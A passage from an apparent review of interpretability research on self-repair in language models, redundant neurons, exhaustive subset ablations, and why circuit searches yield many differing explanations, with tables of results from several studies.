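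They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether a statement was true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. They measured the verdict margin, which for a true statement is the average logit of words like "true" minus that of words like "false". For a false statement, the subtraction is reversed.

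In each model they found one or two MLP neurons, the core, that matter most for the verdict. If a core neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, a dose λ sets it to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. On the true statement, doses of 1, 0 and −1 set it to 3, 2 and 1. Setting it to zero is a dose of −2, which is a stronger signal for "false" than the false statement produces. An ordinary deletion can therefore do more than remove a signal, and the size of the extra effect depends on the replacement value and the prompt.

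Swapping the core neurons to their partner values reduced the gap between the verdicts on true and false statements by 53 to 57 per cent, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues say that the core carries about half of the effect, but this seems too high by a factor of two. If the core alone determined the verdict, a full swap would reverse the gap, reducing it by 200 per cent. On that scale, the core's share is closer to a quarter, which is still large for one or two neurons.

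### A straight line through the doses

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later units respond. Most of these units were MLP neurons, and the rest were channels of attention heads or directions in the weights. All of them had output vectors that promote or suppress words to do with truth. A unit's contribution E is the part of the verdict margin that disappears when the unit takes the value it has on the partner statement. For doses between −1 and 1, they propose that

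E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the unit's contribution that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and γ is the unit's coupling to the core. When γ is negative, the unit contributes less to the verdict as the core's support for that verdict grows. Ahmad and colleagues call such a unit a counterweight. When γ is positive, the unit passes the core's signal on.

One counterweight is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma that promotes the word "wrong". In the intact model it contributed −2.1 to the verdict, summed over a true statement and its partner. After a full swap of the core it contributed +1.1. The swapped core pushes toward the incorrect verdict, so the neuron pushes toward the correct one by opposing the core rather than by taking over its job. At a dose of 0, where the core's signal is absent rather than reversed, the fitted line puts the neuron's contribution at about −0.4.

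Of the 81 later units, 68 followed the law, 52 of them as counterweights. Of the 54 MLP neurons, 49 followed it, 35 as counterweights. A unit counted as following the law if its γ was reliably different from zero, so these counts measure how many units respond to the core, not how straight the responses are. Ahmad and colleagues tested straightness by fitting lines to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and predicting those at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation, depending on the model, but a slight curve fitted clearly better. The responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1.

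They also tested the heads that Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 small. They swapped two of the three name movers and examined the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of these were backup name movers. A negative name mover had the steepest slope, −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two other backups showed no measurable response. The tenth head, the other negative name mover, had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they swapped the first negative name mover along with the core.

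### One mechanism or several

A gradual response is good but not conclusive evidence against a simple switch, because the measured contributions are averages over hundreds of statements. If a neuron switched on at a different dose for each statement, the average would also change gradually.

A negative slope also doesn't show that a unit opposes the answer in the intact network. The eight backups in GPT-2 already supported the right name before the deletion, and their combined direct effect rose from 0.57 to 1.68 after it. We can describe the increase as an extra 1.11 that the deletion recruited or as 1.11 that the name movers had been suppressing, and the straight line fits both descriptions.

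Rushing and Nanda's findings give the second description some independent support. The backups also copy names in ordinary text, and they begin to do so in these sentences when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. So the backups are always able to copy names, but something earlier in the network usually prevents it. Rushing and Nanda speculate that the first head to complete a task leaves a signal that the task is done.

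However, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) found in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* that this signal doesn't simply pass from one head to the next. They deleted heads that copy the right name in six Pythia models doing the same name task, and the backups contributed more. But when they removed those heads' output only from the backups' input, the backups' contribution hardly changed or fell slightly. The backups' response to a full deletion must therefore depend on changes elsewhere in the network.

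Gupta and colleagues also removed roughly the same direct effect from each model and divided the compensation exactly into parts by source. All figures are in logits, and a negative loss means the model favoured the right name more after the removal than before.

| Model | Direct effect removed | Two suppressing heads | Other heads | MLPs | Rescaling | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
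| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The two smallest models have the same architecture and training data, but they repair the same damage differently. In Pythia-410M, most of the repair comes from two heads that normally suppress the predicted name and now suppress it less. In Pythia-1B, heads of this kind contribute nothing, and other heads make up for more than the whole loss. Some of those other heads may also be suppressing heads that Gupta and colleagues didn't label, since the table shows only how much each group changed.

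The three larger models repair only a third to a half of the loss, so conclusions from GPT-2 small may not hold for bigger models, although even 12 billion parameters is modest by current standards. The net figures may also understate how much the larger models react. In Pythia-12B, the direct effects of the other heads rose by only 0.07 in total, but holding the most responsive of them at their original outputs increased the loss by 0.30.

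Standing opposition therefore explains much of self-repair, including the erasing neurons and the late MLP layers in Chinchilla. It may also explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, because replacing a head's output with a random one changes it by a different amount each time. But it hasn't displaced the view that self-repair has several mechanisms. Rescaling is a separate process. Ahmad and colleagues found that it accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the changes they checked, but they swapped activations rather than deleting components, and they accept that deletions shrink the residual stream in a way their swaps may not. Their evidence also comes only from one-word verdicts and one circuit in a small model. They say they can't rule out true backups, which are components that stay idle until a deletion.

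### Ranking by direct and by total effect

In the example at the start of this section, P has a direct effect of 2 and a total effect of 0.8. A component with a direct effect of 1 and no compensation would also have a total effect of 1, so it would rank below P by direct effect and above P by total effect, and both rankings would be correct.

Direct effect is the better guide to which components write the answer in the intact network. It takes little compute to measure, and self-repair doesn't distort it. But it misses any component that affects the answer only through other components. The heads in GPT-2 that detect the repeated name are essential to the task, but they act through the name movers. In Chinchilla, removing early layers did a lot of damage even though they had almost no direct effect. A large direct effect can also be misleading when later neurons reliably erase most of it.

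Total effect includes this indirect work, so it is the right measure for predicting what deleting a component will do, for example when making a model smaller. It is less suitable for explaining how the intact model reaches its answer, since it combines the component's role with the reaction to its absence. Rushing and Nanda think this is often tolerable when the aim is only to decide which components belong in a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even after partial repair. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified.

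On either measure, an opposing component has a negative score. Researchers who sort from highest to lowest and look only at the top scores will miss it, even though it may affect the output as much as the components it opposes. Sorting by absolute value avoids this.

An idle backup scores zero on both measures. Gong and colleagues proved that scores taken from one component at a time in the intact network can't always distinguish such a backup from a component that does nothing. They instead delete the main components first, then rank the others by how much their own deletion effects have grown. For the eight backup heads in GPT-2, this ranking had an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking from the intact model. This test somewhat favours the method, because Wang and colleagues had also identified these heads by their influence after a deletion. In a broader test on twelve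 other cases, the ranking agreed only weakly with the repair that each head actually carried (average rank correlation 0.12). The method also depends on which heads are deleted first. When Gong and colleagues started with other sets of three heads whose deletion did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

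## Testing every subset of a small group of neurons

Gong and colleagues had to choose which heads to delete first, and their ranking of the backups depended on that choice. Researchers can avoid this choice by testing every subset if the group of neurons is small enough. A group of n neurons has 2ⁿ subsets, counting the empty one, so six neurons have 64 and twelve have 4,096.

### When either of two neurons is enough

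*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a very small network in its appendix. The input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two neurons, A and B, each copy X. The output is 1 if at least one neuron is 1 and 0 otherwise, so it always equals X.

Each neuron alone is sufficient. If we delete B by setting it to 0, A still produces the right output on every input, and the same is true of B if we delete A. Neither neuron alone is therefore necessary, but the pair is, because deleting both makes the output 0 on every input.

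A common way to test a candidate circuit for this behaviour is to delete everything outside it and measure how often the output is wrong. The empty circuit is wrong whenever X is 1, so its error is p. The circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are never wrong, so the test can't distinguish between them.

The researcher might then ask for the smallest circuit that passes. This rules out {A, B} but leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. No rule based only on how the network works can break the tie, whether it favours small circuits, simple ones or anything else, because swapping the names of A and B leaves the network exactly the same but turns {A} into {B}. An arbitrary rule, such as taking the neuron with the lower number, would pick one, but we would learn nothing about the network from it.

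The researcher can decide between the circuits with more tests, by setting a single neuron to a fixed value and comparing the network's output with what each circuit predicts. A circuit that leaves out a neuron predicts that changing this neuron has no effect.

| Test | Network's output | {A} predicts | {B} predicts | {A, B} predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | X | X | X | X |
| A set to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
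| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| B set to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |
| B set to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right in every row. For example, when A is 1 and the input is 0, the network outputs 1 but {B} predicts 0. If this test makes up a share m of all the tests, {B} is wrong on at least m(1 − p) of them. A circuit that has failed one test remains ruled out when more tests are added.

Keeping either neuron is enough for someone who wants a smaller network, but predicting what interventions will do requires knowing about both. The extra tests were easy to choose here because we knew how the network was built. In a large network, a second pathway may work only on some inputs, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the right tests in such networks as an open problem.

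### Overdetermination

Philosophers call this situation overdetermination, and it has long been a problem for theories of causation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), David Lewis's 1973 theory starts from the idea that one event depends causally on another if the first would not have happened without the second. If two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and either match is enough to burn it down, the fire depends on neither match. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, accepted that the simplest version of the theory fails when causes are redundant, although he thought symmetrical cases like this one were poor tests because people have no clear judgement about them. Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, count each match as a cause because the fire would depend on either match if the other had not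 been lit. Under the later definition in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), each match is only part of a cause.

Deleting one neuron from an intact network is Lewis's test, while deleting it after deleting others is closer to Halpern and Pearl's. Testing every subset covers every combination of other neurons in the group that could be deleted first.

This work also offers a way to score each cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) defines a cause's degree of responsibility as 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the outcome depends on that cause. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five voters must switch before any single vote decides the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. At 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1. When either of two causes is enough to start a fire, *Tracing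 Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gives each a responsibility of 1/2. Unlike Shapley values, these scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, and in the 11–0 vote they add up to almost 2.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applied these ideas to neural networks. It distinguished overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause stops another from acting, as the name movers in GPT-2 seem to do with their backups. Preemption is easier to discover, because researchers can delete the component they have found and see what takes over. With overdetermination, deleting any single component has no effect, so researchers can't find the first one this way.

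To fix this, Mueller proposes activating neurons as well as deleting them. The table compares the network above with one that outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1.

| Intervention | Output is "A or B" | Output is "A and B" |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1, delete A | 1 | 0 |
| Input 1, delete both | 0 | 0 |
| Input 0, set A to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Input 0, set both to 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting A has an effect only in the "and" network, and activating it has an effect only in the "or" network. A researcher who tries both interventions will find A in either network.

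In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expected that when several neurons had the same effect, their effects would usually add up, so each neuron would still make a measurable difference.

### The six neurons behind "an"

The six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that promote vowel-initial words after "an" come close to the case Mueller was looking for. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets on 100 prompts, with nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same six layers switched off, as in the earlier results. The table gives the mean KL divergence from the intact model's next-token distribution. L14:11888 means neuron 11,888 in layer 14.

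| Neurons kept | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
| All except L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| Only L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| Only L5:3846 and L12:14182 | about 0.2 |
| Only L14:11888 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

If removing neurons only reduced the total probability of vowel-initial words and left their relative proportions unchanged, a divergence of D would mean that these words kept a fraction e⁻ᴰ of their original probability. They would keep about 94 per cent with all six neurons, half with only L14:11888, and 1 per cent with none.

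A ranking by single deletions ranks all six neurons about equally, because removing any one of them changes the divergence by at most 0.01. A ranking by how well each neuron works alone puts L14:11888 clearly first. Both rankings are correct, because L14:11888 has the largest effect by itself, but the other five together work about as well without it.

Replacing L14:11888, the strongest neuron, doesn't require all the others. L5:3846 and L12:14182 together do at least as well as L14:11888 paired with L12:14182, L2:5664 or L13:3604. Someone who builds a two-neuron circuit by starting with L14:11888 could therefore end up with a worse pair than someone who leaves it out, unless they add L5:3846.

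Shilov and colleagues describe the group as "redundant voting", with unequal votes. This fits the divergences, but voting suggests that the neurons act independently, which the experiment doesn't establish. The six neurons are in six different layers, so the later ones can respond to what the earlier ones add to the residual stream. If L14:11888 fires more strongly when L5:3846 is missing, that is self-repair within the group. Recording the remaining neurons' activations after each deletion would help distinguish self-repair from independent action.

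The six neurons are sufficient when the other MLP neurons in their layers are silenced and the attention heads and all other layers still work. The single deletions took place under the same conditions, so their effects may differ in the intact model, where the other neurons might compensate for a missing neuron or themselves depend on it.

The evidence about the group as a whole is better. Shilov and colleagues also took 8,000 prompts ending in "an", without first checking whether the group mattered on them, and deleted only the six neurons. The median divergence was 4.99, while deleting six random neurons usually had almost no effect. So for most of these prompts the intact model needs the group, and nothing outside it can fully replace it. When they deleted nearly all the MLP neurons in the six layers, the median was lower, at 3.15. The tens of thousands of other neurons in those layers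 evidently don't compensate for losing the six, and leaving them on seems to increase the divergence overall.

On a few prompts, deleting the group hardly changed the model's output. Some of these prompts were common expressions, such as "to give you an", where the next word is "example". The model probably has other ways to complete a phrase that appeared many times in its training data.

The name-copying group, which has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, is much less redundant. Losing one neuron, L23:6134, raised the divergence to 7.37, so single deletions would immediately identify it as crucial. How well single deletions rank neurons therefore depends on the behaviour, and researchers don't usually know in advance whether a behaviour relies on redundant neurons.

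### How many neurons it takes to change an answer

In the "an" experiment, a subset is sufficient if it preserves the model's prediction. A subset can also be sufficient to change a prediction, and researchers often present this kind of evidence. In an example from Cammarata's essay, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar", but removing 18 neurons makes it answer "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers has little effect. Yavuz asked whether changing an answer this way requires removing the whole group, and whether removing different neurons would work as well. He used smaller models and his own groups of 12 neurons, so his results don't apply directly to the original 18.

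He wrote 20 two-step questions, in which a model needs an intermediate answer ("Simba") to reach the final one ("Scar"). For each model, he kept the questions where the model answered both steps and the combined question correctly, and where the final answer's logit was at least one higher than the intermediate answer's. He then ran the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), recorded the neurons' activations, and patched them into the combined question at its last token.

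To choose the 12 neurons for a question, he patched the 300 neurons with the largest gradient estimates one at a time. He took the six with the strongest measured effects and added the six others with the largest estimates. Then he patched all 4,096 subsets of the 12. A subset "flips" the answer if patching it puts the intermediate answer ahead of the final one.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
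|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest flipping subset, *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset, median over flipped questions | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Flipped questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |

For each of the 28 flipped questions, a smaller subset of the group was enough to flip the answer, and for 8 of them a single neuron was enough. For 17 of the 28, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer, so two researchers could each demonstrate a flip using entirely different neurons.

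Changing either subset is enough to make the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar", so both subsets are necessary for the right answer. For the right answer, then, they are like the "A and B" network, while the "an" neurons are more like "A or B". The result shows that there are several ways to break the model's answer, but it is not evidence that the model has a redundant mechanism for getting the answer right.

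Disruption also accounts for part of the effect. When Yavuz patched in activations from a different two-step question, the final answer's lead still fell by a median of 85 to 92 per cent, depending on the model. The 12 neurons are nonetheless fairly specific to their question. On other questions, patching the same neurons with activations from the matching first step lowered the lead by only 9 to 18 per cent. When he reworded the original question, the subsets' order of effectiveness barely changed (rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98).

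Separate flipping subsets were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the final answer led by less than four logits, but for only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz calls this exploratory, because he chose the cut-off after seeing the results for Qwen. Still, there is reason to expect this pattern, because a smaller change can overturn a small lead, so more subsets can do it. Whether a group looks unique then depends partly on how close the model already was to changing its answer.

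The counts are slightly uncertain. Yavuz ran these tests in low-precision arithmetic, with errors of up to half a logit, which matter most for questions with small leads. He first counted exact ties as flips, and when he stopped, the Qwen count fell from 4 questions to 3. He also identified the separate subsets from logits alone, without checking what the model would write. He did check the model's written answers for four subsets on the *Lion King* question in Qwen. All four produced "Simba", but they had two neurons in common.

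### When joint effects are smaller than the sum

If the 12 neurons all pushed the same way and their effects added up, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip the answer only if the full group's effect was more than twice the lead. The median effect of the full group was only 1.5 to 1.9 times the lead, yet more than half of the questions in Llama and Gemma had two such subsets. So in some cases the neurons' effects must have partly overlapped, or other neurons in the group must have pushed the other way.

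Yavuz found direct evidence of overlap by comparing each subset's effect with the sum of its neurons' individual effects. On average, a subset's effect was only about 80 per cent of that sum. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs of neurons showed a clear interaction. But 12 neurons form 66 pairs, so if each pair caused a shortfall of 0.3 per cent of the sum, the total shortfall would be about 20 per cent without any single pair standing out. The effects of the neurons for the capital-city questions, by contrast, were almost perfectly additive.

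Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, found larger shortfalls in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells. His units were sparse-autoencoder features rather than neurons. He put together eight groups of three features, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11, mostly related to the same biological process. For each group he deleted every combination and measured the effects on features in layer 17. His measure for a group of three is

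|d(A, B, C)| / (|d(A)| + |d(B)| + |d(C)|)

where d is the change in a later feature, divided by how much that feature normally varies. A value of 1 means that the effects add up. The average was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for groups of three from the same process. In 94 per cent of the 5,000 cases he measured, deleting all three did less than the sum of the single deletions.

Neurons that can replace one another normally have a joint effect larger than the sum of their individual effects, which is the opposite of the result Kendiukhov takes as evidence of massive redundancy. In the "A or B" network, deleting either neuron alone does nothing, but deleting both destroys the output. In the "an" group, each single deletion adds at most 0.01 to the divergence, while deleting all six neurons adds 4.5. In the "A and B" network, deleting either neuron destroys the output and deleting both can't do any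 more, so the ratio of the joint effect to the sum is one half.

Features that depend on each other should therefore give a ratio below 1. Each group had features from three successive depths, so an earlier feature may have been feeding a later one, and deleting either would interrupt the same signal. In that case, both features may carry the same information, but neither could replace the other.

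Another weakness of the formula is that it ignores the direction of each effect. Suppose one deletion raises a later feature by 0.6, another lowers it by 0.4, and together they raise it by 0.2. The effects add up, but the formula gives a ratio of 0.2 instead of 1. The one group that mixed two biological processes also had a ratio of 0.56, slightly lower than the average for related features, so the shortfall may have little to do with features sharing a process. The finding that joint deletions do less than the sum of single ones still helps predict damage in this model, but it isn't good evidence that the model's features are interchangeable.

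### Groups that are too large or never chosen

Adding one neuron to a group doubles the number of subsets. Twenty neurons have about a million subsets, which is manageable. Forty have about 1.1 trillion, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take 35 years. Shilov and colleagues allowed groups of up to 128 neurons, so they could test every subset only for a few of the smallest groups.

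Every result also depends on which neurons were candidates. Both studies chose candidates with gradient scores, and Yavuz also used single-neuron effects, but both measures can miss neurons that matter only in combination. In nine of the flipped questions where the model was confident, any two flipping subsets of the 12 candidates shared at least one neuron, though a separate flipping subset might exist that includes neurons outside the 12. Both studies also intervened only at the last token, so they could not find neurons that act at earlier tokens, such as those in the film's title.

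Searches that test fewer subsets can also miss important neurons. Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise, but a search that starts by deleting the most damaging neuron can't identify one in the "A or B" network, because every first deletion scores zero. Activating neurons one at a time solves that problem but can fail in other networks. Suppose three neurons copy the input and the output is 1 when at least two of them are 1. When the input is 1, deleting any one neuron leaves two active, so the output doesn't change. When the input is 0, activating any one neuron isn't enough to change the output. Both tests would give all three neurons a score of zero, although together they determine the output.

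Testing pairs would solve this example, but tests on pairs can miss larger groups in the same way. Without a score to suggest candidates, searching for the "an" group would have been infeasible. Even a search limited to groups with exactly one neuron in each of those six layers would have had to cover about 9 × 10²⁴ groups.

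## Repeating an analysis with other reasonable choices

When a group is too large to test every subset, researchers can still repeat the search with different data, or a different metric, kind of ablation or threshold, and see whether they get the same answer. Most who have tried this were searching for circuits rather than ranking neurons. A circuit is usually a set of edges, each of which carries the output of one attention head or MLP to a later one.

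### Networks small enough to list every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two inputs. They ran every possible circuit with all other neurons and connections removed, and 85 gave the right answer on every input.

They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit as a series of logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when neither input is on, 1 when one is on and 2 when both are. The neuron is an "or" gate if we count any activation above 0.5 as "on", and an "and" gate if we count only those above 1.5. Because of choices like this, the circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 across all of them.

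They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry its intermediate steps. In an intervention test, copying in these neurons' values from another input had to change the output exactly as changing the matching step of the algorithm would. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching steps to neurons that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

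Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and neurons from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is partly why there are so many. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

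These totals probably overstate the disagreement. Many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that hardly matters, and the test compared only outputs on ordinary inputs. In the "A or B" network, interventions ruled out circuits that had passed such a test. But the 159 matches had already passed an intervention test, so interventions don't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues also found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. They note that having several may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

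### Different circuits for one task

Because nobody can list every circuit in a language model, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, collected a sample by changing only the words in the prompt. Each prompt had five unrelated words, a target word, ten more words and then the first five again, after which the model should repeat the target. They drew three sets of words from each of four frequency bands and three from a mixture, which gave 75 circuits across five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. To find each circuit, they replaced each edge's signal in turn with its value on a prompt without the repetition, and dropped the edge if the output barely changed.

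In the largest model, circuits for different word-frequency bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.37. Repeating the search with new words from the same band gave an index of only 0.39, so nearly all the variation came from repeating the search with new words rather than from how common the words were.

Bayat Makou and colleagues first tested whether these circuits did the same thing by running each one on the other bands. In the four larger models, circuits averaged 88 to 96 per cent accuracy on their own band and 86 to 95 per cent on the others. But in the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 per cent on more common words, while circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72 per cent on rarer words. This is probably because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the edges in the others.

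They then kept only the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions. In the four larger models, these edges performed almost as well as the full circuits, so the edges found in only one condition added almost nothing.

Finally, they copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. The four larger models then produced the first prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, as often as when both prompts came from the same band. However, the patch worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, by which point the model has probably settled on its answer. The result therefore shows that the model stores the answer in the same form across bands, but it is weaker evidence of how the model computes that answer.

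Their methods can detect a real difference, at least when it is large. They trained small transformers on a task with two rules, in which the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or recall the answer from a memorised table. In six models, separate deletions confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLPs. The circuits for the two rules had a Jaccard index of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

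So there is good evidence that one copying mechanism serves all the bands. But low overlap sometimes matters. In the largest model, circuits chosen by a gradient-based search were 2 per cent accurate, compared with 88 per cent for the original circuits, which had the same number of edges.

A circuit's accuracy also depends on which connections researchers keep when they run it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Doing this with the connections common to all five conditions raised accuracy by 22 to 85 points, depending on the model, so an incomplete circuit can easily look complete.

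### Seven choices at once

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small that predict the right name. The search crossed seven analysis choices, with all options taken from published implementations. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the required threshold.

Mahale wanted to know whether circuits could serve as technical documentation under the EU's AI Act, and so used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it involved few or many components. Two randomly picked combinations of analysis choices gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement was "early layers, many components" (41 per cent), followed by "late layers, few components" (28 per cent). The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04.

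| Held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Random seed, which picks the sentences | 73.1% |
| Sentence template | 72.3% |
| Type of corrupted sentence | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Objective of the search | 70.2% |
| Type of ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Size of the resulting circuit | 27.5% |

Of the seven choices, agreeing on a metric would reduce disagreement the most, but not nearly enough. Circuit size, which results from the choices, matters far more. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges, and the statement includes circuit size, so much of the disagreement is between small and large circuits.

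The overall disagreement rate of 27.5 per cent makes the results look more stable than they are, because over a third of the circuits had at least 5,000 edges and all of these produced the same statement. Among smaller circuits, between 34 and 58 per cent of pairs of equal size disagreed. Random circuits with the same mix of sizes disagreed more often overall, at 42.3 per cent, so the searches do find something that random selection does not.

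Mahale also recorded which sentences each circuit got right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60 per cent of the sentences, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. Mahale presents this as an answer to Bayat Makou and colleagues, arguing that interchangeable circuits would succeed and fail on the same sentences.

### Whether the two results conflict

The difference could come from the task or the model, since neither study ran the other's task. Mahale plans to repeat the analysis on Pythia-160M, which may help. But the studies also compared different circuits and used different criteria for what counted as the same.

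In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy on its own band. In Mahale's collection, a third of the circuits have only 10 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges. The smallest circuits are about 51 per cent accurate, roughly the same as guessing between the two names, so they can't share a mechanism for doing the task.

The tests differ too. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly asked whether a circuit works on the inputs used to find a different circuit, while Mahale asked whether two circuits make the same mistakes. Two circuits that are each right 95 per cent of the time but make their mistakes on unrelated sentences would pass the first test and fail the second.

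The Pythia circuits might fail it as well. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits agree on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. But two circuits with accuracy p and unrelated mistakes would agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

which is 79 per cent for an accuracy of 88 per cent and 92 per cent for an accuracy of 96 per cent. The reported agreement is therefore about what unrelated mistakes would produce.

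Mahale's kappa is also hard to interpret because the seed and the template determine which sentences a circuit is tested on, and Mahale gives no separate kappa for pairs tested on the same sentences. If the calculation paired different sentences, kappa would be near zero whatever the circuits did. Different ablations could also cause different mistakes in the same circuit.

The two conclusions are therefore compatible. Many accurate circuits can perform one task about equally well, and a wide range of reasonable settings can also produce circuits that differ in quality and perhaps in function. Resolving what remains unsettled would require running only Mahale's accurate circuits on the same sentences with the same ablation, and measuring both transfer and kappa.

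### Findings about neurons that hold up

Some results about neurons stay the same when the analysis is repeated with other reasonable choices. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) found the same three critical neurons under 16 input conditions. Silencing the critical neurons identified in one model also badly damaged other versions of that model, including ones with different fine-tuning.

*NeST* (2026) used probes to select neurons related to safety. Two different collections of harmful prompts produced lists of neurons with an average Jaccard index of 0.90, although both were contrasted with the same harmless prompts. The lists overlapped less when only the probe's random seed changed, which *NeST* attributes to redundant neurons and neurons near the cut-off.

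A claim about how neuron lists overlap can be more robust than any single list. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tasks from the same domain shared more neurons than tasks from different domains, whether the lists held the top 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 5 per cent of neurons. This pattern can hold even if many neurons on the lists are replaceable.

### What benchmarks reward

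Researchers often judge a search method by how much of a published circuit it recovers. *MechRL* (2026), for example, uses this as one of three checks that a circuit is genuine. If a model has several equally good circuits, a method that finds a different one from the published circuit scores lower even though its result is just as good.

Published circuits can also be poor standards. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the published circuit for completing Python documentation in a small language model. The circuit gave the same answer as the full model only 34 per cent of the time, while circuits of the same size from one automatic method averaged 37 per cent.

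Accepting any sufficient circuit has the opposite fault. In the "A or B" network, {A} alone would get full marks, although it misses B.

The benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, mostly works this way. For a circuit C in a network N, it computes

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures performance on the task and ∅ is the network with everything ablated. One of its two main scores is the distance between f and 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes. Once a list includes one working route, f is close to 1, so a method gains nothing by also finding a backup.

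Mueller and colleagues also included a small model with a planted circuit, where they could check each method's ranking of edges against the known answer.

| Method | Average distance from 1, GPT-2 small, name task (lower is better) | AUROC, planted circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching each edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Gradient estimate, values from another input | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Gradient estimate, average values | 0.29 | 0.78 |
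| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Patching each edge was the best method on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the planted circuit. Some of this difference may be due to the models, and Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for patching because it is slow. The distance score also uses values from other inputs, which favours methods that do the same.

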